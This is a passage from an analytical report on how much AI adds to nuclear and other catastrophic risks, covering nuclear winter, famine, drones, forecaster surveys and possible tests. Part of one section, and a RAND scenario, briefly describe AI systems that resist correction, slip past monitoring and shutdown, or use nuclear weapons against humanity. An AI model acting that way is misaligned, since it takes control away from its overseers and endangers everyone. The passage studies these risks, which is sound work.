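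How long the soot lasts depends largely on how high it rises. Rain removes it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years and spread around the world. Sunlight also warms the dark particles and the air around them, which lifts them higher. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, Mills and colleagues (2014) calculated that stratospheric soot would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting amount. Earlier studies estimated 4 to 6.5 years. With the 8.7-year figure, nearly a third of the soot would remain after a decade, compared with about 8 per cent with the 4-year figure.

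The soot blocks sunlight, so the land cools quickly and rainfall decreases. Mills and colleagues also found that the ozone layer would lose 20 to 50 per cent of its ozone over populated areas, letting in more ultraviolet light. Crops then grow more slowly or fail. In the models Xia and colleagues used, 5 million tonnes of soot from the smallest war cut the calories from major crops by 7 per cent over the first five years, which exceeds any fall in world harvests since records began in 1961. The 150 million tonnes from the largest war cut those calories by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

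Xia and colleagues estimated that 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year after the smallest war, and 5.3 billion after the largest. They assumed that international food trade would stop completely, that each country would divide its food to keep as many people alive as possible, and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

The assumption about trade greatly affects the estimated deaths from smaller wars. In the same models, there would be enough food for everyone after the 100-weapon war if countries shared it equally. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there could be enough if households also wasted no food and people ate all the crops now grown for animals. Governments are unlikely to cooperate that well after a nuclear war, but most of the deaths from a regional war would depend on whether exporting countries kept selling food.

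### Why scientists disagree about the soot

The present dispute began with *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), in which Robock and colleagues found that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities would cause significant cooling for years. They attributed this to the large amount of fuel in modern cities and the strong sunlight that would lift the smoke.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory simulated in detail the fires from the same war between India and Pakistan. They found no nuclear winter in any run. Effects on global surface temperature were much smaller than in earlier studies and lasted no more than five years.

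A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. The soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

*A* × *F* × *b* × *e* × *h*,

where *A* is the area burned, *F* the fuel in each square kilometre, *b* the share of it that burns, *e* the soot from each tonne burned, and *h* the share of the soot that rises above the weather. The first four terms give the total soot, and the two sides are fairly close on that. Reisner and colleagues' fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, compared with the 5 million that earlier studies assumed. But they found that the vast majority of it never rose above about 12 kilometres. If, to use an invented figure, only a tenth did, the stratosphere would receive 0.37 million tonnes.

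Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed about 9 to 13 kilometres up, and found cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. Both sides therefore broadly agree on what that much soot would do once it was high enough, and their main disagreement is about how cities burn.

The amount of fuel affects the answer because more fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces the dispute to different treatments of the soot's source and the kind of fire. Densely packed fuel can feed a firestorm with a strong rising column, but with less fuel, the wind may instead drive the fire along a front.

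*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, published in 2020, combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model. ZME Science reported that fires confined to suburbs had little or no effect on the climate, while fires in dense urban areas could cool the world by 1 to 1.5 degrees Celsius. This suggests that each side could be right about different targets. The result doesn't settle how much fuel there is in the districts of Karachi or Delhi that a weapon might hit, or how much of it would burn under rubble.

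Smoke from recent wildfires in Canada and Australia reached the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further, as the theory predicts. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 250 times less than the smallest war in Xia and colleagues' study. Reisner and colleagues think forest fires and volcanic eruptions support their own conclusion. The wildfires show that the lifting mechanism works, but forest fires are a poor guide to how much soot a burning city would send up.

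### What the National Academies concluded

In 2021 the US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not endorse either side. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no estimate of deaths. It traced the effects from explosions through fires, smoke, climate and ecosystems to society, and found that uncertainty builds up along the way. The least certain parts were the fires and their emissions, and how people and economies would respond.

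The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It thought a state would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled involves more than twice as many weapons as the largest of these scenarios, so their figure of 5.3 billion starving people is best read as the result of an extreme war. But using fewer weapons might not reduce the famine in proportion, because the effect of smoke on sunlight may level off once there is enough of it.

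To reduce the disagreement, the National Academies recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This could show whether the groups' results differ because of their fuel data, fire models or treatment of rain. Engineers would also need better surveys of what modern cities contain, since old urban fires may be poor guides to how cities with concrete buildings and modern fire safety would burn.

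Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes much of the dispute to where the scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally warned of severe cooling, while those at nuclear weapons laboratories have questioned it. Ross points out that nuclear winter weakens the case for a first strike, because the smoke could ruin the attacker's own harvests, and that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. That conflict of interest is a reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. The 2020 study fits the pattern poorly, since it came from Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and still found that dense city fires could cool the planet. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

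### Which wars would count as global catastrophes

The table applies the earlier thresholds to four of Xia and colleagues' scenarios. "Several regions" means at least a million deaths spread over several parts of the world, as Maas and colleagues require.

| War | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Thresholds passed by direct deaths alone | Thresholds passed if the famine happens |
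|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 10 million | 10 million; several regions |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 10 million | All, including a tenth of humanity |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 10 million | All, including a tenth of humanity |
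| Major powers, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 10 million; several regions | All, including a tenth of humanity |

None of these wars would kill a tenth of humanity through the explosions alone, so whether nuclear war meets the strictest threshold depends largely on famine. A war between major powers would meet the lower thresholds regardless of who is right about the smoke.

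If Reisner and colleagues are right, most of the climate-driven famine in the first row would not occur. They did not simulate the larger wars, and their finding about 100 small weapons may not hold for thousands of larger ones, which would burn more fuel over wider areas.

Even without a nuclear winter, the toll would probably exceed the direct deaths in the table, which leave out people who would die later from fallout, disease or the loss of medical care. A war that destroyed the major powers' ports, banks and fertiliser factories could also cause hunger in countries that import food. The National Academies warn of failures spreading in this way through supply chains and financial systems, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the toll.

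### Why catastrophe is not extinction

Even in Xia and colleagues' worst case, about a billion people survive, out of a modelled population of 6.7 billion. Australia would do better than most countries because it grows a lot of wheat, which is little affected there in the models. New Zealand would also avoid the worst effects, though both countries might receive large numbers of refugees. According to the review of extinction risks, nuclear war is unlikely to wipe out humanity directly.

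RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considered the more extreme case of an AI using the world's nuclear weapons to try to kill everyone. It concluded that existing arsenals would probably not be enough. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also put less soot into the air than the asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs. A war between states should be even less likely to cause extinction, because commanders would be trying to defeat an enemy rather than exterminate the species.

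Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives the loss of 90 or even 99.99 per cent of its population. A 99.99 per cent loss today would leave about 800,000 people. The main objection is that survivors, having lost most of their industry and knowledge, might slowly die out or rebuild a much worse society. This is possible, but it would require further events after the war, and the famine estimates don't show how likely those are.

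### Swarms of autonomous weapons

AI might also cause mass death through weapons that it controls directly. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has argued that small drones, each able to find and kill a person without a human operator, could become a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues reproduce the calculation, which assumes that each drone costs $100 and half of all drones succeed. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million, half for the drones and half for delivery. On the same assumptions, killing a million people would take 2 million drones and cost $400 million.

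For comparison, an American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft that carries it, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. Either could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms would probably be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Swarms could still appeal to a state that has no access to nuclear materials.

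Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon build enough armed drones to kill a million people. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that the world would buy about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. But civilian manufacturers produced around 5 million drones in 2020, and Maas and colleagues acknowledged that converting all of that production to weapons could make a million deaths possible.

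The war in Ukraine has made the argument about production out of date. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. That is over 2,000 times the number Janes had expected the whole world to buy in ten years. The comparison is not exact, because Janes was counting larger and more expensive aircraft. But a single country at war can evidently obtain millions of armed drones a year, for several hundred dollars each.

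The war between Russia and Ukraine also shows why millions of drones would not necessarily kill millions of people. Most small attack drones fly only tens of kilometres, and both armies use jamming, netting and shelter against them. Neither side has come close to killing one person for every two drones, the rate Aguirre assumes. At one death for every 20 drones, killing a million people would take 20 million drones. At $500 each, they would cost $10 billion, excluding delivery, and the attacker would have to get them within range of undefended people in several parts of the world.

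Most of Ukraine's small attack drones need a human pilot, so the number of trained pilots limits how many can attack at once. Better AI could remove that limit by choosing and following targets itself, which would allow a few people to launch thousands of drones. Maas and colleagues concluded that drone swarms are unlikely to kill a million people soon. That still looks right, but the main obstacles are now range, defences and delivery more than factory output.

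Drones could kill more people by spreading a biological agent or attacking nuclear power stations than by carrying small explosives. The death toll from a biological attack would depend mainly on the agent, so that danger would belong under biological weapons. Maas and colleagues also point to mass killing by a government within its own borders, where the victims might have few defences. Their definition of a global catastrophe would exclude this, however many people died.

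### Great-power war without nuclear weapons

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan could do global harm even if neither side used a nuclear weapon. Forecasters in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) gave an 11 per cent chance of a large-scale military conflict across the Taiwan Strait by 2030. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China at 2 per cent if Beijing took control of the island and 1.5 per cent if it tried and failed. By these estimates, about 98 of every 100 such wars would stay conventional.

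The figures for nuclear use seem low, since they imply that a war over Taiwan would barely raise the chance above the forecasters' overall estimate of 1.3 per cent. But even if the true chance were ten times higher, most wars over Taiwan would not involve nuclear weapons.

Hu and colleagues cite projections that a Taiwan war would cost the world more than $10 trillion, about a tenth of its yearly output. That matches Bostrom and Ćirković's economic figure for a global catastrophe, although prices have risen by about half since they wrote. The war would probably have to last longer or spread well beyond the island to meet a threshold based on deaths. AI would then contribute mainly by helping to start or prolong the war, because ordinary shells, missiles and blockades could cause most of the deaths.

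## How much risk AI adds, compared with other routes to catastrophe

AI has never caused a nuclear war, so estimates of how much risk it adds depend on judgement, mostly that of forecasters. Taken at face value, answers to the most relevant survey question imply that restricting AI in nuclear command would remove 7 to 20 per cent of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. That would be enough to satisfy the third premise. But the answers estimate the effect of only one policy, and AI's total contribution to the risk could be larger or smaller.

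### The odds of a nuclear catastrophe

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. In a shorter survey, 401 members of the public gave a median of 10 per cent. Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' figure is about 1 in 400 a year and the superforecasters' about 1 in 2,000.

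The experts disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance at 1 per cent or lower, and another quarter at 18.5 per cent or higher. Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the median expert's answer. The third of experts who guessed worst had a median forecast of 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the third who guessed best. Perhaps the most alarmed experts know their field less well. But people also tend to assume that others agree with them, so anyone with an extreme view would guess badly.

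It is unclear whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast rare events decades ahead. Experts know more about the weapons, but people who expect a nuclear war have more reason to make a career of preventing one, so the experts' estimates may be too high.

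These estimates are too imprecise for a twofold difference between two surveys to mean much. In 2022, the 88 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier project that Williams and colleagues summarise, gave a median chance of 1.8 per cent that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2050. Two years later, superforecasters put the chance of a far smaller disaster, 10 million deaths by 2045, at only 1 per cent. The extra five years cannot explain why the larger disaster got the higher estimate. Different people answered the two surveys, and in 2022 many feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

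### Wars, submarines and false alarms

Participants in the 2024 study also estimated how their forecast would change if they knew a particular event would happen before 2030. The last column of the table divides the forecast given the event by the overall forecast, so 1 means no change. Each cell gives the experts' median first and the superforecasters' second.

| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Effect on the forecast of catastrophe |
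|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills over 500 people in a year | 5%; 1.8% | × 3.1; × 2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25%; 19% | × 2.3; × 1.9 |
| A state fires a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3%; 0.1% | × 3; × 3 |
| American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines become significantly less reliable | 25%; 20% | × 1.1; × 1.0 |
| All declared nuclear states say that humans will control launches | 37.5%; 6% | × 1.0; × 1.0 |

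Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe would change if confidence in submarines' ability to retaliate were lost, mainly because of better detection. The median participant's forecast did not change, although a quarter of the experts would at least have doubled theirs. Participants were also asked about nuclear forces becoming more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats, including cyberattacks and software that finds mobile missiles. The median effect was to multiply the forecast by 1.0 among experts and 1.1 among superforecasters. Most participants apparently did not think that making retaliation less certain would greatly increase the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. This is evidence against the view that AI adds much risk through the first-strike route, though it comes from opinions about a situation that nobody has experienced.

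Multiplying an event's chance by its effect gives the rough share of nuclear risk that lies in futures where the event happens. For a conflict between Russia and the United States, that share is about 16 per cent (5 per cent times 3.1). For a launch on a false alarm, it is about 4 per cent on the experts' figures and 0.3 per cent on the superforecasters'. So even if AI caused every false-alarm launch before 2030, these would account for only a small part of the total risk. The share could grow later, since the forecasts of catastrophe run to 2045 and armed forces may rely on AI much more in the 2030s.

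AI could also add risk by making a conventional war more likely. Suppose it raised the chance of a Russia–US conflict before 2030 from 4 to 5 per cent. On the experts' figures, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would then rise from about 4.9 to 5 per cent. The conflict would be a quarter more likely, but total nuclear risk would rise by only about 2 per cent, because most of that risk comes from other sources. AI would have to affect many kinds of crisis at once to add much more.

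Even this probably overstates the effect, because participants said how their forecasts would change if they learned of an event, which is different from what the event would cause. Someone who learns that China will invade Taiwan also learns that China's leaders will accept great risks, and that alone would raise their forecast of nuclear war.

### What one AI policy would change

In a second survey a few months later, Williams and colleagues asked about policies and told participants to count only the effects that each policy would cause. One policy would require the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to adopt a joint framework by the start of 2027 for assessing the risks of AI models in NC3, the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The framework would cover features of the model, such as its error rate and exposure to cyberattack, as well as the importance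 of its task and how independently it worked. The five states would then declare a moratorium on the uses they judged to be high-risk, while all other uses of AI in NC3 could continue. They would also begin talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against NC3.

The median expert estimated that this policy would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent (a relative risk of 0.8), and the median superforecaster estimated 7 per cent (0.93). About a fifth of the experts thought it would make no difference, and nobody in either group thought it would increase the risk. The experts considered it about as useful as having every nuclear state review its own systems for possible accidents, and slightly less useful than a secure communications network for crises. They gave a 20 per cent chance that the five states would adopt it by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 9 per cent.

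The result is odd given the last row of the table, where a promise of human control over launches had no effect. Participants may have seen more danger in AI that helps inform decisions than in automated launch. They may also have expected a moratorium to achieve more than a statement.

Applying the median relative risk of 0.8 to the experts' median forecast of 5 per cent would give a fall of one percentage point, to 4 per cent, but the median fall was half a point. These figures are consistent because each expert started from a different forecast and gave a different relative risk, so the median fall need not match a calculation from the other two medians. An example with five invented experts reproduces all three medians.

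| Expert | Chance without the policy | Relative risk | Chance with the policy | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| B | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% | 0.4 |
| C | 5% | 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| D | 10% | 1.0 | 10% | 0 |
| E | 20% | 0.7 | 14% | 6 |
| Median | 5% | 0.8 | 4.5% | 0.5 |

The average fall in this example is about 1.5 points, nearly all of it due to expert E. Estimates were also uneven in the real survey, where a quarter of the experts expected a fall of at least 3 points and a quarter expected none. The half-point figure describes the typical expert well, but anyone who thinks the alarmed minority might be right would judge the policy more effective than that figure suggests.

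The experts' figure, a fall of half a percentage point in the probability of a disaster that kills at least 10 million people, would prevent at least 50,000 expected deaths, or about 2,400 a year until 2045. The superforecasters' median fall was 0.04 points, which gives about 190 a year. The experts' figure would justify a serious diplomatic effort, and so would the superforecasters' if the effort took few resources, since a nuclear catastrophe could kill many times more than 10 million people. Going without the policy makes a catastrophe 25 per cent more likely on the experts' median and about 8 per cent more likely on the superforecasters'. Both are well above a 1 per cent increase, such as from 1 in 100 to 1.01 in 100, which would leave most people's priorities unchanged.

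### Why the policy does not measure AI's whole effect

The policy would leave much of the danger in place. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel would not take part, and the moratorium would not cover AI used for conventional targeting, submarine hunting or forging videos. It also would not slow the race for advanced AI.

A formula in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) helps to show how much a policy of this kind could miss:

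risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Risk can be calculated as the product of threat (the actors who might do harm and their capabilities), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let them do it) and consequence (the damage that follows). AI may increase all three. If it raised each by 10 per cent, risk would rise by 33 per cent, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33. A policy that reversed only the rise in vulnerability would lower risk from 1.33 to 1.21 times its level without AI, a relative risk of 0.91. Someone who judged AI's contribution by the policy's effect alone would conclude that AI accounted for 9 per cent of the risk, when it accounted for 25 per cent.

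There are also reasons to think 0.8 exaggerates AI's contribution. Talks among the five states could build trust that reduced the danger from causes unrelated to AI, and participants estimating the policy's effect could properly include that reduction. More importantly, the policy would ban harmful uses of AI but keep helpful ones, such as software that catches false alarms, whereas removing all AI would eliminate the helpful uses too.

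This example starts from the experts' 5 per cent and uses invented numbers for the rest. Suppose the policy lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, to 4 per cent, by preventing half of the harm from AI in NC3. The full harm is then 2 points. If AI also prevents false alarms that would have added 1.5 points, removing AI altogether would lower the risk by only half a point. If it prevented 2.5 points of risk instead, AI would be lowering the risk on balance, and the policy would still have a relative risk of 0.8.

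Participants may also have overestimated the benefit of each policy when judging it separately. Multiplying the experts' medians for the survey's six general policies gives a combined relative risk of 0.35, but when Williams and colleagues asked about all six together, the experts' median was 0.5. Some policies may prevent the same wars, in which case a better hotline would provide part of the benefit attributed to AI rules even without those rules. The superforecasters showed the opposite pattern, with 0.64 from multiplication and 0.58 for the whole set, so this is only weak evidence of overestimation.

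None of these questions is a counterfactual test, which would compare the same world with and without the AI. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that most nuclear experts think some uses of AI in nuclear command add enough danger to be worth restricting. Superforecasters agree but expect a much smaller benefit from the restrictions.

### Whether nuclear forces will adopt AI

AI can add risk through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) only if armed forces put it there. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported forecasts from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A team of professional forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance that the United States would make an artificial neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI, an essential part of its NC3 by the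 start of 2028, and a 15 per cent chance that China would. Tasks that counted included selecting targets, planning missile trajectories and removing noise from signals.

These numbers look low because the question also required credible public reports of the change by 2038. One forecaster put the chance that the United States would adopt the technology at 60 per cent, and the chance that the public would find out if it did at 35 per cent, for a combined chance of 21 per cent. The same forecaster's figures for China were 70 and 15 per cent, for a combined chance of about 10 per cent. The team could therefore think China was more likely to adopt the technology and still give it a lower number.

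The definition is also ambiguous. The United States has arguably met the condition if the machine learning that American analysts already use on satellite pictures counts as an essential part of target selection. Otherwise, the forecast concerns a use of AI closer to the missiles themselves.

Any estimate of harm should take account of forecasts of adoption, though these do not measure harm themselves. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a state adopts such software, and adoption would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter, the expected increase in that risk is 15 per cent. Wehsener and colleagues also report a 19 per cent chance of an air or naval incident with military casualties between American and Chinese forces before 2028. Such a crisis would probably be the first real test of the software.

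### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents results from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, participants forecast the risk of a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. They gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the first, progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the second, progress is rapid, and by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

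The table sets the LEAP experts' medians beside those for nuclear weapons from the 2022 tournament, which used a similar threshold.

| By | AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | Nuclear catastrophe, 12 experts | Nuclear catastrophe, 88 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

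The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of each participant's total catastrophe risk that came from AI. The median share among experts was about 30 per cent if AI progress is slow and 67 per cent if it is rapid. If the forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 are right, the world is closer to the rapid scenario, though that scenario also requires AI to have physical skills.

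The published summary doesn't make clear whether a nuclear war that AI helped to cause would count. It uses the phrase "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. If a president ordered a strike after AI software misread a radar signal, the war would be AI-related, but many people would say that the president had caused it. Participants also seem to have disagreed on this. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate.

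With rapid progress, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe made up 30 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 7 per cent and again leaves about 5 points. Subtracting medians is crude, as the five invented experts illustrate, but the risk from other causes seems hardly to depend on how fast AI advances. If the experts had expected rapid progress to make nuclear war much more likely, and had counted such wars under other causes, the risk from those causes should have been higher with rapid progress. They may have counted those wars under AI, expected few of them, or thought that AI would prevent about as many catastrophes of other kinds.

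The nuclear part of the risk from AI might be roughly 1.6 percentage points. The median expert thought restricting AI in NC3 would remove a fifth of nuclear risk, and nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 per cent. The 1.6 points would be most of the 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe if AI progress is slow, and about a sixth of the 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear war and for the policy give only about 0.3 points. These calculations combine estimates from three groups of people, and they apply an estimate about 10 million deaths to a far larger disaster. They also assume that rapid progress would not raise the nuclear part, which is doubtful because a sudden lead in AI might tempt a rival into preventive war.

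### Pandemics, loss of control and infrastructure

Besides strategic instability, there are at least three other ways AI might lead to mass death. Someone could use AI to help make a dangerous pathogen and release it. People could lose control of an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and resists correction. Or an attacker could use AI to disable power grids, water supplies and other infrastructure. The table applies the same criteria to each.

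| | Nuclear war through instability | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of control over AI | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible scale | Tens of millions; billions if famine follows | Tens of millions; perhaps far more | Up to everyone | Usually small; millions only if failures last for weeks |
| Steps needed | AI worsens a crisis; a leader fires; the war reaches cities | A group wants mass death; AI fills gaps in its knowledge; it makes and releases the pathogen; the disease outruns the response | Developers build a very capable system; miss its real goals; fail to stop it; it kills on a huge scale | Attackers get in; disable many systems at once; repairs fail; people run out of water, food or medicine |
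| Safeguards | Deterrence, human judgement, separate sensors | Limits on AI models, checks on DNA orders, vaccines | Testing, monitoring, shutdown | Backups, manual control, repair crews |
| Evidence | Real weapons and near misses; little on AI's effect | Many past pandemics; little on AI's effect | Mostly arguments and laboratory tests | Many small attacks; none with mass deaths |
| Overlap with older risks | Almost complete | Large | Small | Large |

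The number of steps is a poor guide to risk by itself, because anyone can divide a scenario into more steps. A route with three steps at 10 per cent each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being completed, while one with five steps at 50 per cent each has about a 3 per cent chance. The hardest step matters more. For a pandemic, it is probably making the pathogen, which takes practical skills that a chatbot can explain but not perform. For nuclear war, it is a leader's decision to fire, which no government has made since 1945. The weapons already exist and can be launched within minutes.

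A pathogen copies itself, so a small group could cause harm far out of proportion to its resources. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of humanity at the time. COVID-19 caused roughly 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021, enough to pass the 10 million threshold. A deliberately designed disease might be worse than either. Deterrence also works badly against people who want everyone to die or who don't expect to be identified, whereas a government that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation.

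Attacks on infrastructure are much more common and much less deadly. In 2017, Russia attacked Ukraine with malicious software that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, a thousandth of the $10 trillion in Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a global catastrophe. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The LEAP experts expected $46 billion for 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, which is still far from a global catastrophe. To kill a million people in several regions, an attacker would have to keep power and water off for weeks while engineers tried to restore them. That seems possible only for a state, and probably only during a war.

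The median expert in LEAP gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Participants ranked cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the most likely source, followed by military systems, ahead of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. But this ranking may not hold for disasters that kill 10 million people. A biological attack could be one of the rarest events on the list and still account for a large part of the expected deaths.

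The evidence is weakest for loss of control, because nobody has yet seen its later steps. This danger is also the hardest to fit into the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, a weakness in the oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system itself into a threat. Safeguards that work on today's models might fail on more capable ones, and developers might not find out in time. But a forecaster who thinks such systems are decades away can reasonably give this route a very low probability for now. Opinions differ more about loss of control than about nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone accepts.

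Loss of control also overlaps least with older risks. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids were dangers before modern AI and would remain so without it. One route can also lead to another. An attack on a power grid could disable a warning radar and start a nuclear crisis, and an AI system beyond human control might release a pathogen. Anyone adding up the risks has to assign each such case to a single route so that it is counted only once.

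None of these forecasts divides AI-related risk among the routes, so any ranking requires judgement. Infrastructure attacks probably come last, because failures would have to last a long time to cause mass death. The order of the rest depends on what AI becomes. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes between seeing AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, which spreads through fallible institutions, and seeing it as an increasingly autonomous power. If AI stays a tool, instability may well rank first or second, since a rushed leader with misleading information could start a war without any new scientific capability. If AI comes to outperform the best scientists and act for long periods without supervision, pandemics and loss of control probably rank above instability. Governments might then also fear each other's laboratories enough to threaten war over them, so the danger from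 instability could grow even as its share of the total risk fell.

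## What evidence would settle the question

Evidence can show how much AI changes the chance of nuclear war and how often such a war would reach a given death toll. But what death toll counts as a global catastrophe, and whether a risk factor belongs on a list of such risks, are choices about how to use a term, which evidence cannot settle.

### Why waiting will not settle it

Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 at 5 per cent, including AI's contribution. Another thinks AI adds nothing and puts it at 4 per cent. If 2045 arrives safely, the first analyst will have given that outcome a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.96. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours the first view:

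0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.99.

A ratio of 1 would favour neither analyst. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would end up 49.7 per cent confident in the first. Peace would have to last for about 220 such periods, or 4,000 years, before it favoured the second analyst by ten to one.

Even a catastrophe would not settle the question by itself. If two equally credible analysts had put its probability at 5 and 4 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25, which would raise confidence in the first analyst from 50 to only 56 per cent. Investigators could learn more by tracing what caused the war, if they and the records survived.

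A test is useful if its result is much more likely under one view than the other. Suppose a result had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if AI adds risk and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. Seeing it once would raise the probability that AI adds risk from 50 to 80 per cent. Five kinds of evidence could come closer to this standard than waiting would.

| Evidence | Result that would suggest AI adds risk | Result that would suggest it does not | Who holds the data |
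|---|---|---|---|
| Detection trials | Software finds nearly every launcher or submarine and keeps track of it | Software finds more of them but still misses or loses several | Armed forces and intelligence agencies; almost all secret |
| Audits of warning systems | More false alarms reach leaders with AI than without | Fewer do, and the system still detects real attacks | The forces that run each system; mostly secret |
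| Wargames with AI advisers | Teams with AI advice use nuclear weapons more often | They do so equally often or less often | Researchers; mostly open |
| Records of real crises | Leaders escalated because of something AI produced | AI exposed an error or had no influence | The governments involved; often secret for decades |
| Forecasts conditional on adoption | Forecasters expect adoption to cause much more danger | They expect little change, or less danger | Researchers; open, though adoption may be secret |

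The first four bear mainly on the premise that AI makes first use more likely, and the forecasts on the premise that AI's contribution is large. None of them would help much in judging whether first use would grow to global scale. That depends on what leaders would do after the first explosion, for which there is almost no data, and on the smoke from burning cities, which scientists can study openly.

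### Detection trials

A state can test tracking software on its own forces. It might hide 20 missile trucks, let their crews use tunnels and decoys, and have two groups of analysts search for them in the same satellite images and intercepted signals, with only one group using the new software. A navy could run old sonar recordings of one of its submarines through the current and new software, then check the results against the submarine's log.

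Even a perfect score would leave an attacker in doubt. If the software found all 20 trucks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, it would miss 14 of 100 launchers. The crews would also use their own country's tricks, which may differ from the rival's.

Secrecy keeps almost all of this evidence from outsiders. A state that could find its rival's launchers would keep quiet so that the rival did not change its habits, and a state that could not find them would have little reason to admit it. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from official silence.

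As a partial substitute, Williams and colleagues wrote a forecasting question for a panel of experts to judge in 2030. The panel is to decide whether better detection has made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable since January 2024. Unless the panel has access to secret trials, its verdict will be better evidence of specialists' beliefs than of sonar's capabilities.

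### Warning systems with and without AI

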